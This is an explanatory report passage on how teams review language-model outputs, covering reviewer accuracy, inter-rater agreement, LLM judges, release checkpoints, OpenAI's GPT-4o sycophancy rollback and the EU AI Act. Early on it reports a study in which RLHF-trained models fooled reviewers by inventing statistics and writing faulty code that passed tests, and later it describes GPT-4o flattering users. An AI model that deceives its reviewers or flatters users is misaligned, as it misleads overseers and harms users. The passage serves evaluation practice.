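In one task, 35 reviewers each had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a two-choice question about a long passage. They could see the passage and the model's argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The reviewers judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

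| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of ratings for this task | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

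After the training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but reviewers approved more of them. The reviewers don't seem to have been careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, up from 540).

The trained model was better at inventing evidence. In one case it made up statistics to support a wrong answer, and the reviewer wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Its faulty programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on their own tests, and some of the faulty programs passed every test. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who spot-checks a few outputs could be fooled the same way.

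*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with the earlier paper's training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference version of the experiment with a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while getting worse at the task.

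This greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, though Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk plausible. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment. Whatever made the model persuasive, the reviewers did make mistakes, many of them before the training. Guessing at random between the two answers would have given an error rate of 50%, so 40.8% is poor for reviewers who could consult the passage.

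Most teams can give reviewers more than three minutes, and some can hire specialists, but specialists miss things too. Engineers had vetted every task in SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI's later audit found many faulty ones. The auditors had the advantage of knowing that a strong model kept failing those tasks, so they could look for a reason. A team can copy this by sending reviewers the cases where a good model fails or where two checks disagree.

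Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. Liu and colleagues, for example, first blamed the model for nearly all the defects in their own graders.

### Tiredness, missing knowledge and private data

Anthropic lists fatigue among the weaknesses of reading transcripts, along with uneven coverage and differences between reviewers. It gives no figures for how much accuracy drops over a long session. A team could measure this by adding outputs with known verdicts to the transcripts under review and comparing the reviewer's mistakes early and late in a session.

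Reviewing more carefully doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge an output, and sometimes nobody has that knowledge yet. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed builds an agent for insurance work. When a decision is made, an expert can check the reasoning but can't yet see the result. The team learns that the decision was wrong only later, from a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

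Privacy rules can prevent reviewers from seeing any customer outputs. One of Nahar and colleagues' interviewees said that responses to Microsoft's commercial customers were "eyes off", meaning that developers couldn't read them. Such a team has to review its own test conversations or ones that customers have agreed to share, and both may differ from most customers' conversations.

### Letting a model do some of the reading

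Several Microsoft teams used an LLM judge for a first pass and then had people check its verdicts. Nahar and colleagues saw a risk that people would trust the judge too much and stop noticing its mistakes. Some teams used an LLM judge to check whether generated code had valid syntax, which an ordinary program does better.

In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also used human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a judge can be confident and wrong. Suppose the judge is confident about 900 outputs a day, and 2% of them are faulty. An expert who checks 45 of them at random has a 40% chance of seeing no faulty output that day (0.98⁴⁵), but only about a 0.2% chance of seeing none in a week.

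A model can also help find failure types, but a person should start the review. Husain and Shankar want a person to annotate at least 30 traces before looking at an agent's suggestions. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, advises building the list of failure types from human notes instead of asking a model to invent one. His tool updates the list as the person writes and searches earlier records for each new pattern. Starting with the person presumably keeps the model's guesses from determining what counts as a failure.

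Asking a model whether a record looks right works badly, according to the interview *How to Master AI Evals*. In class demonstrations for the Husain and Shankar course, ChatGPT was given a raw trace and rated the assistant correct, missing its errors. These were teaching examples from 2025 that used a very general question. Newer models given a precise question can do much better, as they did when checking SWE-bench for unfair tests.

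### A stopgap or a lasting need?

Of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 12 began with what they called "vibe checks", informal trials that rely on a feel for good output. These checks can be quite orderly. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, asked whether each reply would sound like a real person if read aloud, and recorded a mark in a huge spreadsheet.

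Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are necessary because of how language models work, and that researchers should support them rather than try to replace them. They say that correctness often depends on who is asking, and that a general-purpose model may do well on a standard benchmark but badly in a particular product. They contrast this view with earlier studies, which treated manual testing as a burden or as a temporary phase until metrics improved. Pan and colleagues also think human review could remain as a deliberate part of the design. In their survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

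There is also a good case for relying less on manual review. "Humans don't scale", as one interviewee put it, and a product with a million users produces far more text than anyone can read. Anthropic says that human review need be used "only occasionally" once an LLM judge has proved robust. Of the 51 users Itzhak and colleagues surveyed, 82% had tested models informally, and 83% were interested in tools to make this testing more structured or automated. Their approach keeps the user's personal judgement but records what the user tests and how they judge the replies, so that software can repeat the test.

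The fact that people still review by hand is weak evidence that they always will. Developers in 2025 may have done it because their tools were poor, and interviews about current practice can't rule that out. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed.

*Will today's evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years* (hamel.dev, 2025) gives a better argument, which is that even a perfect model might solve the wrong problem. The model has only what its users tell it, and people often need to see outputs before they can say what they want. However capable the model is, somebody has to decide whether the recipe app may ask about allergies before suggesting a dish.

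But this argument covers only decisions that nobody has made yet. Once the team has ruled out meat in vegetarian recipes, checking the next thousand recipes for chicken requires no new decision, and an LLM judge that the team has tested on known cases can do most of it. Manual review is probably a stopgap for checks like these. How much reading still requires new decisions will depend on how often new kinds of cases come up, so a team that adds features every week will have more to read than one whose app and users have hardly changed in a year.

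## What should a team do when its reviewers disagree?

Two careful reviewers can give opposite verdicts on the same reply from a recipe app if nobody has decided whether the app may ask about allergies. In collaborative evaluation, several people, often from different professions, judge the same outputs and decide together what counts as acceptable. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest that testing may need domain experts as well as software testers, because only the experts know enough to validate outputs in a specialised field. Adding reviewers also leads to more disagreement, and how a team should handle it depends on the cause.

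### Agreeing on what to judge

In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, 13 of 19 participants described workshops or meetings held to reach a shared understanding of what to evaluate. One participant organized a "disambiguation session" and found that the designers and product managers were talking about the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something quite different. The group settled on groundedness, partly because the product managers could understand it. The participant also admitted it was the measure colleagues "were rejecting the least".

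The same participant's colleagues could only offer to "monitor for trends" if the groundedness score was 0.5. They had agreed on what to measure but not on how good the result had to be, and a workshop should settle both.

Teams often kept working with experts after the first meeting. A team building a retail product interviewed people before its workshops, showed them the product and collected their comments. It later built a platform on which interior designers scored the outputs. On another team, two or three people worked through outputs together. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend asking experts to explain why an output fails, and holding a 30-minute meeting each week to update the criteria. Six participants also kept written records, such as cards that gave each measure the same definition across a company's products. One team said its records had saved it weeks of work, but nobody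 measured this.

### A slip, a vague rule or a real difference

Reviewers may disagree because one of them made a careless error, because the criterion is unclear, or because they want different things from the product. Suppose a chef and a dietitian judge the same 100 recipes from the app without seeing each other's verdicts, and disagree on 20. They then meet and compare their reasons:

| Disputed recipes | Number | What the discussion revealed | Cause |
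|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian recipe containing fish sauce | 5 | The chef had overlooked it four times and the dietitian once | Careless error |
| 40-minute recipe for a user who wanted a "quick" dinner | 9 | The chef had allowed 30 minutes and the dietitian an hour | Unclear criterion |
| Recipe with a lot of butter and cream | 6 | The dietitian wanted healthy everyday meals, and the chef cared more about taste | Different aims |

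A reviewer who made a careless error will usually correct it after seeing the evidence. Otherwise, the criterion may be unclear or the reviewers may want different things. To find out which, the team can write a sharper rule and ask both reviewers to apply it. If "quick" now means 30 minutes and both are content with that, the criterion was unclear. If they apply the rule in the same way but still disagree about whether the team should have it, they want different things. For example, a limit of 20 grams of butter per portion would make their verdicts match, but the chef would still think the rule made the app worse.

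A team can also measure carelessness directly. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post on Qure.ai's engineering blog, describes a system for checking people who annotate audio recordings. Each batch of 30 includes three check recordings that trusted staff have already annotated, and the annotator can't tell which they are. One batch is weak evidence, since someone who makes mistakes on 10% of recordings has a 73% chance of getting all three right (0.9³). Over ten batches, the chance of getting all 30 check recordings right falls to about 4% (0.9³⁰).

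Hidden checks like these should include only cases whose answer nobody seriously disputes. If the team used the chef's verdict on a buttery recipe as the correct answer, the dietitian would look careless for disagreeing.

Criteria are often unclear about trade-offs. A rubric may include accuracy and brevity without specifying which matters more when one reply is more accurate and the other is shorter. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that an LLM judge can match a person's verdict in such a case even though the rubric doesn't favor either reply.

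But a rule for trade-offs won't remove every disagreement, because people also score the separate qualities differently. The same paper examined 2,707 comparisons from MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between model replies. Raters' preferences conflicted with their own scores on these qualities only 0.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced those scores with the average of other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%, because raters often judged the same reply's strengths differently.

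### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. The chef and the dietitian's verdicts look like this:

| | Dietitian passes | Dietitian fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Chef passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **Chef fails** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 recipes, so raw agreement is 80%. This sounds high, but both of them pass most recipes and would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

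κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Each reviewer passes 80% of the recipes. By chance, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, handles more than two reviewers.

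With only 100 recipes, the estimate is also imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.13 to 0.62.

### What kappa does not reveal

Raw agreement is 80% in every row of the next table, but kappa varies widely.

| Both pass | Both fail | Only the chef passes | Only the dietitian passes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −0.11 |
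| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.41 |

In the first three rows, kappa falls as failures become rarer. Kappa may therefore drop when a team improves its product, even if its reviewers are as careful as before. It helps to report the counts too. In the original example, 30 recipes were failed by at least one reviewer, but only ten of those were failed by both. These counts are more useful than a kappa of 0.38 to someone deciding whether to trust a rejection.

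A low correlation between reviewers' ratings can also be misleading. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated a language model's answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The average rank correlation between two experts was only 0.158, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. But on at least one quality, nearly all the scores were close to the maximum. When almost every answer gets a 4 or a 5, experts can rank the answers quite differently while giving them very similar scores.

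In the last row of the table, the chef is more lenient in all 20 disputes, yet kappa is slightly higher than when the disputes split evenly. In the original example, the chef was consistently stricter about time and the dietitian about butter, which produced an even split that looks like random error. Kappa can't distinguish these causes, so somebody has to read the disputed recipes.

High agreement between reviewers does not show that their verdicts are right. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared three leading LLM judges on 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the 32 models being judged almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72. Sharing a rubric's structure accounted for 62% of the total agreement. The researchers concluded that the judges were relying on the same surface features, and that agreement was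 lowest on the best outputs. People with the same training could similarly share a blind spot.

### Rewriting the task

Anthropic's January 2026 guide treats disagreement between experts as a fault in the task. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task and be able to pass it themselves. Otherwise, the task needs work. One example in the guide is a task that requires an agent to write a script but doesn't specify where to save it, even though the tests check only one location.

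The best argument for this view is that ambiguity adds noise to the scores. If the verdict on a recipe depends on whether the chef or the dietitian reviews it, a five-point rise after a prompt change might only mean that the chef reviewed more of the second batch. Rewriting also saves work, because defining "quick" settles all nine of those disputes and any similar ones later. Anthropic adds that two engineers can read the same specification differently, and that writing tests early makes them resolve the difference.

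But a team can also get agreement by making the test worse. Any two people will agree on whether a reply contains the words "fried rice", but that check would fail a good reply that suggests an omelette. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem with LLM judges. A model split the rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and clarified the ones that caused the most disagreement, without consulting any human verdicts. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. A team that rewrites a criterion should therefore check the new wording against verdicts from the people whose judgment the criterion is supposed to represent.

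Reviewers may still disagree about some tasks, however the tasks are rewritten. Anthropic's guide says that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and it advises teams to compare LLM judges with expert judgment often. When the experts disagree, the team still has to choose which one the LLM judge should match.

### Giving one expert the final say

In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" with the final word on quality, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. Others can still give their opinions. They argue that this avoids conflicting labels and the paralysis caused by having too many decision-makers. If a team seems to need five experts to judge one conversation, its product's scope may be too broad.

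This arrangement is quick and makes somebody responsible for a consistent standard, which matters when a team has to label hundreds of examples for an LLM judge. Husain and Shankar think it usually works, based on their experience teaching and consulting, but they make exceptions for large organisations and products that serve several cultures.

The weakness of relying on a single reviewer is that nobody else can catch their mistakes. The reviewer can decide that 40 minutes isn't quick, but fish sauce in a vegetarian recipe is still an error if they overlook it. One expert may also misjudge how other people will react. The team whose training chatbot struck a young Black woman as patronising had not noticed the problem, so giving one member the final say would not have helped.

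Both risks are smaller if a second person reviews a sample. When several people do annotate, Husain and Shankar suggest this procedure:

1. Everyone labels the same examples independently.
2. The team measures agreement and collects the cases where labels differ.
3. In a meeting, the reviewers ask which part of the rubric caused each dispute and what rule would make the next such decision clear.
4. They add that rule, or an example, to the rubric and relabel the affected outputs.
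5. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

### Keeping the spread of judgments

The usual way to combine several people's labels is to keep the majority label and discard the rest. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues against doing this by default. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, and prefers it to "disagreement", which implies that only one view can be right. In one example, a person asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent", which readers can reasonably take as a yes or a no.

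Plank accepts that majority votes make sense for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird. But an earlier study she cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and a majority label hides which items they are. Removing the disputed items wastes data, and models trained only on the undisputed ones can do worse. Plank therefore asks researchers to publish each person's label, along with information about the annotators where they can do so responsibly.

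Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates how a majority label can hide the extent of disagreement. Two comments can both be labeled "toxic" even though people were far more divided over one than the other. In a product, the same label could cover both a reply that almost everyone dislikes and one that offends a particular group.

Measuring the range of opinion takes more raters per item than finding the majority verdict. The Decoder reports that in Google's study the usual three to five raters per item were often too few. If 60% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five will have a majority for "not toxic" about 32% of the time. The study found that a team should spend its budget on many items with fewer raters each if it only needs majority verdicts, and on fewer items with many more raters each if it wants the range of opinion.

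Plank's paper argues for a way of building datasets, and she says that separating errors from real variation is still an open problem. Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. A product team also has to decide whether the app suggests the buttery recipe, and knowing that opinion is split isn't enough to make that decision.

No single one of these approaches would handle all 20 disputes between the chef and the dietitian. The dispute over fish sauce needs only a correction, and recording both verdicts as legitimate would be a mistake. A clearer definition would resolve the one over "quick". For the dispute over butter, the team should keep both verdicts, note who gave them and why, and then ask whoever sets the requirements to choose. That person might also let users say whether they want a light meal, and then the chef and the dietitian could each be right for different users.

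### When one reviewer would accept either verdict

A single reviewer may also find two verdicts reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the reviewer lacks context or because a word such as "toxic" has no exact definition. Most rating tasks still make the reviewer choose one answer, so the other verdict is not recorded.

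Suppose 100 people rate a comment, and those who find both answers reasonable choose between them at random. These two situations would look identical:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 60 | 30 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 40 | 10 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 60 |
| **Result when everyone must choose one** | 60 toxic, 40 not | 60 toxic, 40 not |
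| **People who find "toxic" reasonable** | 60 | 90 |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that when each reviewer picks only one answer, nobody can recover all the answers the reviewers considered reasonable unless the task tells them what to do when several seem right. They propose letting each reviewer select a "response set" of every answer that could reasonably apply.

This matters when a team chooses an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Suppose the judge and the people find the same comments debatable, but when each must choose one label, the judge picks "toxic" and the people pick "not toxic". The judge will seem inaccurate even though it agrees with them about which comments are debatable. Another judge might match their labels more often while disagreeing with them about which comments are debatable.

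The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine models on 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering qualities such as toxicity, factual consistency, relevance and the fluency of summaries. Each item had at least three human ratings. The study chose the best judge by several measures of agreement, then checked how well that judge decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property was. The paper reports that judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

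In an earlier version with eight models, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh on the toxicity task. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with people's.

The old datasets contained only single choices, so Guerdan and colleagues calculated the human response sets in these comparisons instead of collecting them. They used a range of assumptions about how often a person who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. They based the range on how the language models behaved, and people may behave differently. The 31% is also the worst case. The experiment is good evidence that the standard method can choose a poor judge, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

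The remedies are easy enough to try anyway. A team can add a "maybe" option and tell reviewers to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. If it already has a large set of items rated with single choices, it can take a small part of that set and collect both a single choice and every verdict the reviewer finds reasonable. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating worked almost as well as having reviewers mark all reasonable verdicts for every item. Choosing several answers may take reviewers more effort, and some might use "maybe" to avoid hard cases.

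Response sets also let whoever uses the verdicts decide how to treat debatable outputs. With the same ratings, the moderator of a children's website could block every comment that might reasonably count as toxic, while the moderator of a forum for adults could block only those that nobody could defend.

### Whether discussion helps

Two 2026 experiments tested whether discussion makes verdicts more accurate, but neither compared groups of people with individuals reviewing a product's outputs. In one part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each group contained one person and two LLM judges. The researchers gave some judges a sound starting view and others a mistaken one. All of them followed a debate and then deliberated together.

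The people became more accurate at each stage, whatever view they started with. The well-informed LLM judges improved from 84% to 99% after the debate, but lost the gain when they deliberated with the others.

People became more confident as they became more accurate, and those who began with the sound view remained more confident than those who began with the mistaken one. By the end, the two groups' average confidence was 78.5 and 73.2 out of 100, respectively. Confidence was therefore some guide to who was right, but the gap in confidence was much smaller than the gap in accuracy, which was at least 27 percentage points at every stage.

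In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three language models discussed 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and the researchers compared their ratings with the verdicts of human experts. Each group's agreed rating was slightly more accurate than the average of its members' first ratings. Groups of people may gain more or less from discussion, since members can defer to a senior colleague or know things that the others don't.

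There is a stronger case for having reviewers judge separately before they talk. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9% of them. If they read the outputs together and the second always goes along with the first, the team still misses 30%. Separate reading also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, about 4% will be rejected by at least one of them. The reviewers can clear up many of these when they meet, and they only need to discuss the outputs they disagreed on.

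A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers miss the same things, which is a reason to pair a chef with a dietitian rather than another chef. Reading everything twice doubles the work, so most teams will want to do it only for a random sample and for outputs where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

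## At what points should outputs be reviewed, and who is responsible?

Magalhaes and colleagues suggest that teams "designate specific roles or checkpoints for reviewing model outputs during development". A review checkpoint is a set point where named people must examine outputs before work continues. The paper gives the suggestion one sentence and doesn't specify which roles should review outputs, when they should do so, or what a reviewer may decide. Magalhaes and colleagues also advise making someone responsible for the prompts. A few of their student teams had misunderstandings about how to write them.

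The table is one way to fill in the details.

| Checkpoint | Question | Who answers | Evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a test | Would it pass good outputs and fail bad ones? | The author, and a colleague who hasn't seen the expected output | The requirement, and outputs already known to be good or bad | Use, rewrite, undecided |
| A test fails | Is the output wrong, or the test? | A developer, then a subject expert if necessary | The full record of the run, and several repeats | Wrong output, faulty test, undecided |
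| Before a release | Is this version good enough for its users? | One named person, after hearing the reviewers | Test results, reviewers' notes, user trials, unsettled cases | Release, block, undecided |
| After a change of model or prompt | What is different, and do we want it? | Whoever is responsible for the prompt | Old and new outputs for the same inputs | Keep, revert, undecided |

An "undecided" verdict needs a person to settle it, a deadline, and a rule for what happens in the meantime. Otherwise the team tends to treat it as a pass on release day. After a prompt change, the natural rule is to keep the old version, because it still works. Before a release, the team might hold the new version back or give it to a few volunteers.

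The early checkpoints matter because problems found late are easy to ignore. An interviewee told van der Maden and colleagues that the usual response to a problem found near launch was: "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The interviewee preferred to start by listing the outcomes the team wanted to prevent, turn those into requirements, and tie every test to a requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement the product has broken.

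### Who owns the tests and who owns the decision

There is little evidence on how teams should divide this work. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it most effective to have a dedicated team maintain the testing software while subject experts and product teams write most of the tests and run them. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tests, because they are close to the users. The company gives no figures comparing the arrangements, and a small firm would struggle to copy this one. At Descript, which makes a video editor, the product team defines the criteria, LLM judges apply them, and people check the judges periodically.

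Neither arrangement determines who acts on a bad result. An interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study said that when they asked whether the team would withdraw the product if its scores were bad, "no one answers". Another worked on a legal product where the employer, vendor, users and engineers all cared about different things. Several people can supply evidence, but somebody has to choose between their priorities.

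### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. Engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one candidate. Automated tests measured the candidate's performance in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff talked with it at length, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares their reactions. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

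The April candidate included new training rewards based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

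The new version of OpenAI's model did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company therefore had only the testers' vague complaint to weigh against the good results, and it released the new version.

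OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

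*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in A/B tests were more likely to return daily to the new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had reported that HH felt off. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

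OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. This and the account of the Slack discussion could both be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, the process had no step for turning a suspicion into a test.

GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also too sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A team that compares each version only with the last one can miss a fault that grows gradually, so it also needs to compare versions with some fixed examples of the responses it wants.

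### A checkpoint that could not block

On 2 May OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even without exact measurements and even if the A/B results were good.
- It would add sycophancy tests and give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
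- It would announce small updates too, and list their known limitations.

These promises were made a week after the failure, so they don't show how the new process worked in practice. But they address the main weakness, which was that the expert testers had noticed something the numbers didn't show, and the process didn't specify what to do about their doubts.

That doesn't mean any uneasy tester should be able to stop a release for good. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about the ones that turned out well. If they had objected to all five, a veto would have stopped good updates along with the bad one. "Slightly off" is also hard to act on because it doesn't identify a specific fault that an engineer could fix.

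It would be better to let testers delay the release while the team finds a way to test their doubt. The testers could have given HH and the older versions the same 100 bad business ideas and counted how often each version praised them. This was feasible, since Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Another A/B test based on approval would have been a poor check, because the testers suspected that the model won approval by flattery.

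### After a change of prompt

Changing even one line of a prompt can justify a review of outputs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in spring 2026. One was an instruction to keep final replies under 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool uses under 25. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

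Another change reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning so that it would respond faster. At the checkpoint, Anthropic already had test results showing slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but it misjudged whether users would prefer intelligence or speed. It reversed the change after nearly five weeks.

The remaining fault was a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as the tests. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Adding another reviewer who saw only the same part of the code might not have helped much.

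Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It will also gradually release any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, with a waiting period for problems to appear. Smaller teams can follow van der Maden and colleagues' advice to change one thing at a time and write down the change, the date, the effect, and whether they kept it.

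### What the law requires and what is only advice

The European Union's AI Act will make parts of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain tools for hiring or medical diagnosis. Its *Article 17*, on quality management, requires procedures for testing before, during and after development, a stated frequency for those tests, and a procedure for managing modifications. *Annex IV* requires test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons" and a description of the output the provider expects.

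These provisions require set stages and named people, but they don't require a person to read outputs at each stage. A signed report on automated tests might satisfy them.

The obligations are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became law in July, postponed them. A guide on a software vendor's site, Whitenack's *EU AI Act compliance audit log*, gives the dates in the provisional agreement as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Smaller companies may use simplified documentation and scale their procedures to their size, but they must still protect people to the same degree.

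A European standard, EN 18286, offers a ready-made way to meet Article 17. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as requirements and guidance for companies that provide AI systems. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's commentary on the draft, explains that once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, following it will create a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume the company complies with the rules the standard covers. A company can choose another method, but Annex IV requires it to describe that method in detail.

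Other guidance is only advisory. For example, the *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, suggests ways to comply. A recipe app is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so its team can treat all of these rules as advice.

### Choosing which outputs go to a person

An interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study thought evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". Stakes alone are a poor guide, though, because a person adds little where the automatic verdict is almost certainly right. Two signs that the verdict may be wrong are a request unlike anything in the tests and disagreement between graders.

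The rule for when an LLM judge should abstain works here too: a person should check an output if the expected cost of a wrong verdict exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose the recipe app produces 10,000 replies a day and a check costs £1. With invented but plausible figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Type of reply | Replies per day | Chance the automatic verdict is wrong | Cost of a wrong verdict | Expected cost per reply |
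|---|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions an allergy | 50 | 1% | £500 | £5.00 |
| New kind of request | 40 | 10% | £20 | £2.00 |
| Ordinary request, graders disagree | 200 | 30% | £2 | £0.60 |
| Ordinary request, graders agree | 9,710 | 1% | £2 | £0.02 |

A person should check all 90 replies in the first two rows. Checking all 200 disputed replies would cost more than it saved, but many of the disputes may come from the same unclear rule. If reading 20 of these replies leads to a clearer rule, that rule will help in grading every later reply of that kind. The team should still read a small random sample of the last row to catch errors the graders share.

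The same reasoning applies to releases. OpenAI's automated tests and A/B results agreed about HH, but the expert testers disagreed with them. A team that looks for conflict only among its automated graders would have had no warning.

### Delay, habit and cost

Checkpoints often slow a team down less than it expects. According to Anthropic's guide, an A/B test takes days or weeks to give a clear result, and reviewers can read outputs during that time. The longer delays come from cases that nobody settles, so each case needs a deadline. A team can accept more risk when a change is easy to reverse and a mistake would do little harm in the meantime.

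Reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading. If a checkpoint has never blocked a release, the product may be good, or the reviewers may not be paying attention. The team can find out which by using hidden check cases, like the ones Qure.ai gives its audio annotators.

Reviewers may also reject a new version just because they liked the old one. The testers who worried about GPT-4o's tone could have been reacting to the change itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder, although experts consulted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries considered it safer. Showing reviewers old and new outputs without labels reduces this bias, unless the style reveals which version is which. Reviewers can also say which requirement an output breaks or whom it might harm. If they can't, the verdict should be "undecided", since a vague objection may still be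 right.

The strongest objection for a small team is the cost of staffing four checkpoints, but one person can fill several roles, and a prototype without users needs little more than the first two checkpoints. It is still worth letting someone other than the person responsible for growth delay a release, because anyone working towards a growth target has a reason to believe a favourable A/B test. In October 2025, for example, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

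### One failed test, from flag to record

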